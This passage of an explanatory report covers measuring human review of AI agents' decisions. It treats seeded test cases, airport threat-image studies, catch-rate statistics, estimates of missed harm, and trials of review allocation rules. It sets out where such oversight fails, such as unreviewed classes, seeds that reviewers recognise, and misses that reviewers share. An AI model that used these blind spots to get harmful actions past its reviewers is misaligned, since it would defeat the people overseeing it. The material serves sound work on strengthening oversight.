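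Reviewers can know that tests happen without knowing which cases are tests. The ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate detection in real cases.

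Seeds also take review time. A hundred seeded production changes take 600 minutes, and at $35 of harm prevented per minute, reviewers could have used that time to prevent $21,000 of harm. That is about half of what the company loses every day if its catch rate is 13.6% rather than the 70% it assumed.

### How many seeds

The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / number of seeds)

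If reviewers catch 14 of 100 seeds, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. This shortcut treats errors in both directions as equally likely, which isn't quite right for rates near zero. An exact calculation finds the lowest and highest true rates that could plausibly produce 14 catches, about 8% and 22%.

That range is wide, but it can be enough for a decision. Reviewing refunds breaks even at a catch rate of 26%, so if the 100 seeds were refunds, the company could conclude that reviewing them loses money. Judging one reviewer is harder, because a person who catches 5 of 33 seeds could have a true rate from about 5% to 32%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many seeds.

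### Threat images at airports

Airports have run seeded tests for decades. In threat-image projection, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the software reports whether the threat was fictional, and the screener then checks the real bag without the added image. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which 4% of bags had a fictional threat added, a low rate but well above that of real threats. In the EU, screeners who score below a minimum need further training.

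*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that these scores predict how well people detect real threats. It analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport and compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the smuggled item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they caught of the projected ones. Seeded scores are therefore better for comparing people, or the same people over time, than for estimating how much real harm gets through.

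Unrealistic tests probably explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag, where more objects can hide them. A seeded permission request for full control of every system is similarly unrealistic because the threat is too obvious.

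Easy tests also fail to separate good reviewers from poor ones. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared screeners' scores on odd and even days. Over one month, the correlation was 0.19 for cabin baggage, where almost everyone scored near the top, and 0.70 for checked baggage, which had harder images. The checked-baggage images also included harmless bags, so the airport could measure false alarms. False alarms matter because people differ in how readily they object. Among the cabin screeners, the rate of alarms with no projected threat ranged from 0% to 19%.

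Buser and colleagues measured the same property as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If r is the reliability of one set of tests, then a set k times as long has a reliability of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the length of a test set with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises its reliability to 0.82. At this airport, reaching 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison, took about 100 tests per person. Reaching 0.9, which is advisable before a score affects someone's job, took 481 on average. The number of tests needed rose over the four years as scores bunched near the top, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%. At two seeds a day, each of the example company's reviewers would reach 100 in 50 working days.

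### Whether seeds improve detection

Seeds make harm look more common, which might counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with students that tested this. In the first, 102 people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Detection in the 250 real displays improved when 50 extra displays were scattered among them, all containing a T that the software pointed out afterwards. Detection also improved when a block of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T, was inserted in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

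In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O, and Becker and colleagues varied how many of the extra targets were of each kind.

| Share of extra targets that were this letter | Gain in detecting it, in standard deviations |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

People got no better at finding a letter that never appeared among the extra targets. The third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, suggests why. Detection rose from 68% to 76%, but people didn't look at more items before giving up. They looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays.

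The fourth experiment, with 81 people, gave feedback to only about half of them. Detection of the more common extra target rose from 71% to 79% across both groups, and the gain didn't depend reliably on feedback. People given feedback scored higher overall, but their advantage was not reliably larger when the extra targets were present, so the groups may have differed to begin with. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that feedback on every case makes people miss more rare targets, but Caruso and colleagues point out that feedback given only where targets are common leads people to expect more of them.

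*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports a less encouraging result from a test of whether known targets could replace the second reader in breast screening. In simulated double reading, two people examined each image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person examined each image and used the time saved to examine extra images with known targets, which raised target prevalence from 4% to 44%. Each of the two experiments had 34 participants, mostly students, and only 14 of them were first readers.

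When the targets were letters, there was weak evidence that the extra images helped people tell targets from background. When the targets were blurred discs, which looked more like tumours, people found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. They told targets from background about as well as with double reading, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Becker and colleagues compared adding targets with doing nothing, while Chen and Howe compared it with using a second reader. The targets also differed, since a T is obvious once someone looks straight at it but a blurred disc remains a matter of judgement. Seeds may therefore help reviewers notice a wrong account number, but only make them stricter about whether a permission is appropriate. Both studies also used far more known targets than a company could fit into its review budget. The example company should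 use seeds to measure detection, and vary them. If it kept seeding gift-card refunds, reviewers might learn to catch only those, and the measured catch rate would rise while the real one stayed the same. Comparing scores on familiar and new kinds of seed would reveal this.

### Estimating total harm

Seeds can't show how much real harm there is. For that, the company needs random reviews with known chances of selection, which it can weight as described earlier and correct for what reviewers miss:

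estimated harm = sum, over the harmful decisions found, of loss / (chance of selection × catch rate)

Suppose the company spends 90 minutes a day on random reviews of refunds, emails and edits. It spends the other 810 minutes reviewing all the permission grants and a random 85 of the 180 production changes. The catch rate is 70%. One day, reviewers find two harmful production changes and one harmful refund.

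| Class of decision | Reviewed | Chance of selection | Harmful ones found | Estimated harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permission grants | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 | $0 |
| Production changes | 85 of 180 | 47% | 2 | $60,500 |
| Refunds | 16 of 800 | 2% | 1 | $35,700 |
| Customer emails | 11 of 2,000 | 0.55% | 0 | $0 |
| Workspace edits | 3 of 7,000 | 0.04% | 0 | $0 |
| Total | | | 3 | $96,200 |

With a 2% chance of selection and a 70% catch rate, the one harmful refund found represents about 71 harmful refunds, or about $35,700 at $500 each.

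The total is close to the true average of $106,700 only by luck, since the refund figure is more than four times too high and the $40,000 of expected harm from permission grants is missing. The three catches prevented $20,500 of harm, or 21% of the estimate, while this plan prevents 43% on average. A single day's estimate has a standard error of about $117,000, more than the total, mostly because one harmful grant would add $286,000. Averaging over 100 days reduces the standard error to about $12,000.

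Collecting more days of data doesn't correct an error in the assumed catch rate. If reviewers caught only 35%, the estimate would settle at half the true harm. Someone also has to confirm each rejection, because a single sound refund wrongly counted as harmful would add $35,700 to the estimate.

### What two reviewers both miss

If two people review the same cases without seeing each other's verdicts, their overlap gives another estimate of what they miss:

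cases both missed = (cases only A caught × cases only B caught) / cases both caught

Suppose A catches 30 harmful decisions and B catches 28, including 21 that A also caught. A alone caught nine and B alone caught seven, so both missed an estimated 9 × 7 / 21 = 3. This assumes that B, which caught 70% of the cases A caught, also caught 70% of the cases A missed.

The formula fails when both people miss the same things. In Anthropic's test, where the true number is known, it gives 6 × 800 / 137, or about 35 dangerous commands that both the testers and the automated check missed. The actual number was 110, even though the two sets of errors were only weakly correlated.

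Differences in difficulty are enough to cause this. Suppose there are 50 obvious harmful decisions, of which each reviewer catches 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which each catches 10%. On average, both reviewers catch the same 41, each catches 9 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 41. The formula gives an estimate of 2 for the number both missed. It gives the right answer when applied to the obvious and subtle cases separately, but a company can do this only if it knows which cases are subtle. If the evidence of harm isn't in the request, adding reviewers won't reveal it. The estimate is best treated as a minimum, so a high estimate still means the company has a problem.

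### Comparing two allocation rules

The easiest way to compare rules is a replay, in which the company applies a new rule to last month's decisions, marks those the rule would have selected for review within 900 minutes a day, and adds up the harm among them. Because of the selective-labels problem, an unweighted replay is biased toward the old rule. Using randomly selected reviews, with their weights, removes that bias but leaves little data. In 20 days, the 90 minutes a day of random reviews described above would find about six harmful refunds, emails and edits.

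A replay also can't show how reviewers would respond to a different mix of cases, or how long agents would have waited. To measure both, the company has to run the two rules on randomly chosen halves of the work. Each half needs its own reviewer time, or a rule that sends too many cases to review will delay the other rule's cases. With only three reviewers, it may be simpler to choose the rule at random each day, though habits formed under one rule may carry over to the next day. Since random assignment makes the potential harm equal on average under both rules, the company can compare how much harm each one stops without estimating the total.

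How long this takes depends on how rare the harm is. The improved scores for production changes described earlier would raise the number of harmful changes caught from 2.10 a day to 3.22. For counts of rare, independent events, the variance equals the average, so an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.10 + 3.22) / (3.22 − 2.10)² ≈ 33 days under each rule

Suppose a new procedure raised the catch rate for permission grants from 70% to 80%. Reviewers would catch 0.16 harmful grants a day instead of 0.14. By the same formula, detecting that improvement would take about 5,900 days under each procedure, or more than 23 years of working days. Detecting it with seeded grants would take about 290 seeds per procedure.

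Neither method is much use against people who adapt. If someone learns over several months that nobody checks refunds under a certain amount, last month's records and a 66-day trial may both end before the fraud begins.

### Signs of failure

Routine figures are still useful as warnings. Each of these signs has at least one harmless explanation, so the company should run the check before changing the allocation.

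| Sign | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals get faster | Easier cases, more skill, or approval without reading | Seed harmful cases of the same kind and compare the catch rate with earlier months |
| Catch rate falls later in a session | Tiredness or habit, or harder cases arriving late | Place matched seeds early and late at random |
| Rejections become rarer | Better agents, or reviewers more reluctant to object | Compare catch rates on seeds, and have a second person recheck random approvals |
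| Harm appears in unreviewed classes | Chance, a change in the agents, or someone exploiting the gap | Add random reviews in that class, and see whether the harm follows an update or comes from a few accounts |
| The oldest case in the queue keeps getting older | More arrivals, slower reviews, or routine cases that never reach the front | Compare arrivals and review times with last month, and track age separately by priority |
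| Seed scores rise but incidents don't fall | Reviewers recognise the seeds, or the seeds don't resemble real harm | Use new kinds of seed, and compare the seeds with recent incidents |
| Reviewers catch harm but losses continue | Slow fixes, or damage done before the review | Time each step from the action to the fix |
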